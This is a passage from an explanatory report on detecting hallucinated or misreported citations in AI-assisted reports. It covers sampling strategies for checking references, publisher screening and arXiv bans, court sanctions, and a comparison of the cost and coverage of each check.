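3. The writer tags each statement with the author, year and page, and says whether it is background, method, finding or limitation.
4. The writer compares it with the original PDF and discards it if it fails, instead of trying to repair it.
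5. The writer assembles the draft from the surviving statements and checks each paragraph against the sources again.

The final check matters because participants used other AI tools to polish the draft, and those tools could change "rose" to "fell" in a statement that had already been checked.

All 18 participants completed the course and said they would recommend it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it made citations more accurate or record how many statements participants discarded. Most participants were volunteers, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that busy colleagues would accept the extra work.

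Training does not guarantee that people catch errors. In the trial reported by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, flawed suggestions misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Which references to check first

A reader without time to check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a report has 40 references, 4 of them false, and the reader recognises a false one on opening it. The chance that five random checks find nothing is

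36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

so the chance of finding at least one is 43%. With ten checks it is 70%, and it takes 21 to exceed 95%.

If four references in a list of 40 are false, checking ten at random will find only one of them on average, so a false reference in the sample is a good reason to check the rest. Even if nine were false, ten random checks would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

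Random checks are also a poor way to protect the report's conclusion. If the conclusion depends on three of the 40 references, five random checks will include all three only about once in a thousand times. A reader who deliberately checks those three can still check two others.

It makes sense to check the claims behind the conclusion first, because an error there can waste more time than an error in a background claim. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false and takes 5 minutes to check. If a false claim behind the conclusion would lead to ten hours of rework, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes. If a false background claim would lead to ten minutes of rework, skipping the check loses an average of one minute, which is less than the check takes.

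The most important figures to check are those that would change the recommendation if they were wrong or reversed. If a brief recommends a jobs programme because graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the reader should open Moreau and Lindt's article, confirm which year each figure belongs to, and recompute any percentage change. Once the important figures are confirmed, a few random checks give a rough idea of how reliable the rest is.

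### Screening and bans

Publishers can check references before publishing a paper. Naddaf and Quill report that Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find suspicious references and then checks them by hand. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions because they contained fake references. The journal does not allow authors to resubmit the rejected papers.

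The publisher Frontiers uses software that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, although some turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all its journals with Grounded AI's tool. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions aren't affected and there are no signs of wider misconduct.

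Screening clearly stops some papers, but its overall effect is uncertain because editors might have rejected some of the same papers for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references in preprints remained in the journal versions, but their data end in August 2025, and publishers have been adding screening tools since.

arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked model output, including hallucinated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. There seem to be no published figures on the ban's effect. Its deterrent value depends on the chance of detection, which has been low, since most fabricated references have got past arXiv's moderators. A ban also can't deter authors who don't know that their reference list contains a false entry, though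 it gives them a reason to look.

### Court sanctions

Lawyers are more likely to be caught, but penalties have not stopped false citations. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had repeated the mistake, and that at least one other lawyer was sanctioned the same week for continuing after a warning.

Damien Charlotin's count of court decisions appeared to be growing exponentially in autumn 2025, before it levelled off. Sanctions may have contributed to the slowdown, but so could better software, or judges no longer writing a decision about every case. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing, a flat count would mean fewer errors per AI-assisted filing, but nobody knows how many such filings there are. Many people in his database represent themselves, so they don't face professional discipline.

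### What each measure catches, and what it costs

| Measure | Source does not exist | Source does not support the claim | Figure is reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| urlhealth | Finds most dead links | No | No | Extra rounds of model work |
| *CiteAudit* | Found 95% of faulty references in its own test | No | No | 11 seconds per ten references, plus a look at each flag |
| Warning or confidence label | Only if the reader then checks | Only if the reader then checks | Only if the reader then checks | Almost none |
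| Publishers' screening | Often | Sometimes, if the source is off the topic | No | A manual check of each flag |
| Checking key figures | Yes, for those figures | Yes, for those figures | Yes, for those figures | Minutes per figure |
| Checking every sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the checker compares direction as well as numbers | Minutes per sentence |

The software in the table does not detect reversed figures. Claim-locked reporting can prevent them, but only when the results are already in structured form, so for most reports someone still has to read the source.

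That reading can use up the time AI saved. Suppose a report with 100 cited claims takes 20 hours to write by hand, and a model drafts it in one hour with the user's help. Checking every claim at 5 minutes each takes another 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the user still saves more than half the time. The saving disappears if each check takes more than about 11 minutes, which can easily happen when the relevant passage is deep in a long PDF. Someone who writes the report by hand also has to check it, but has already read the sources.
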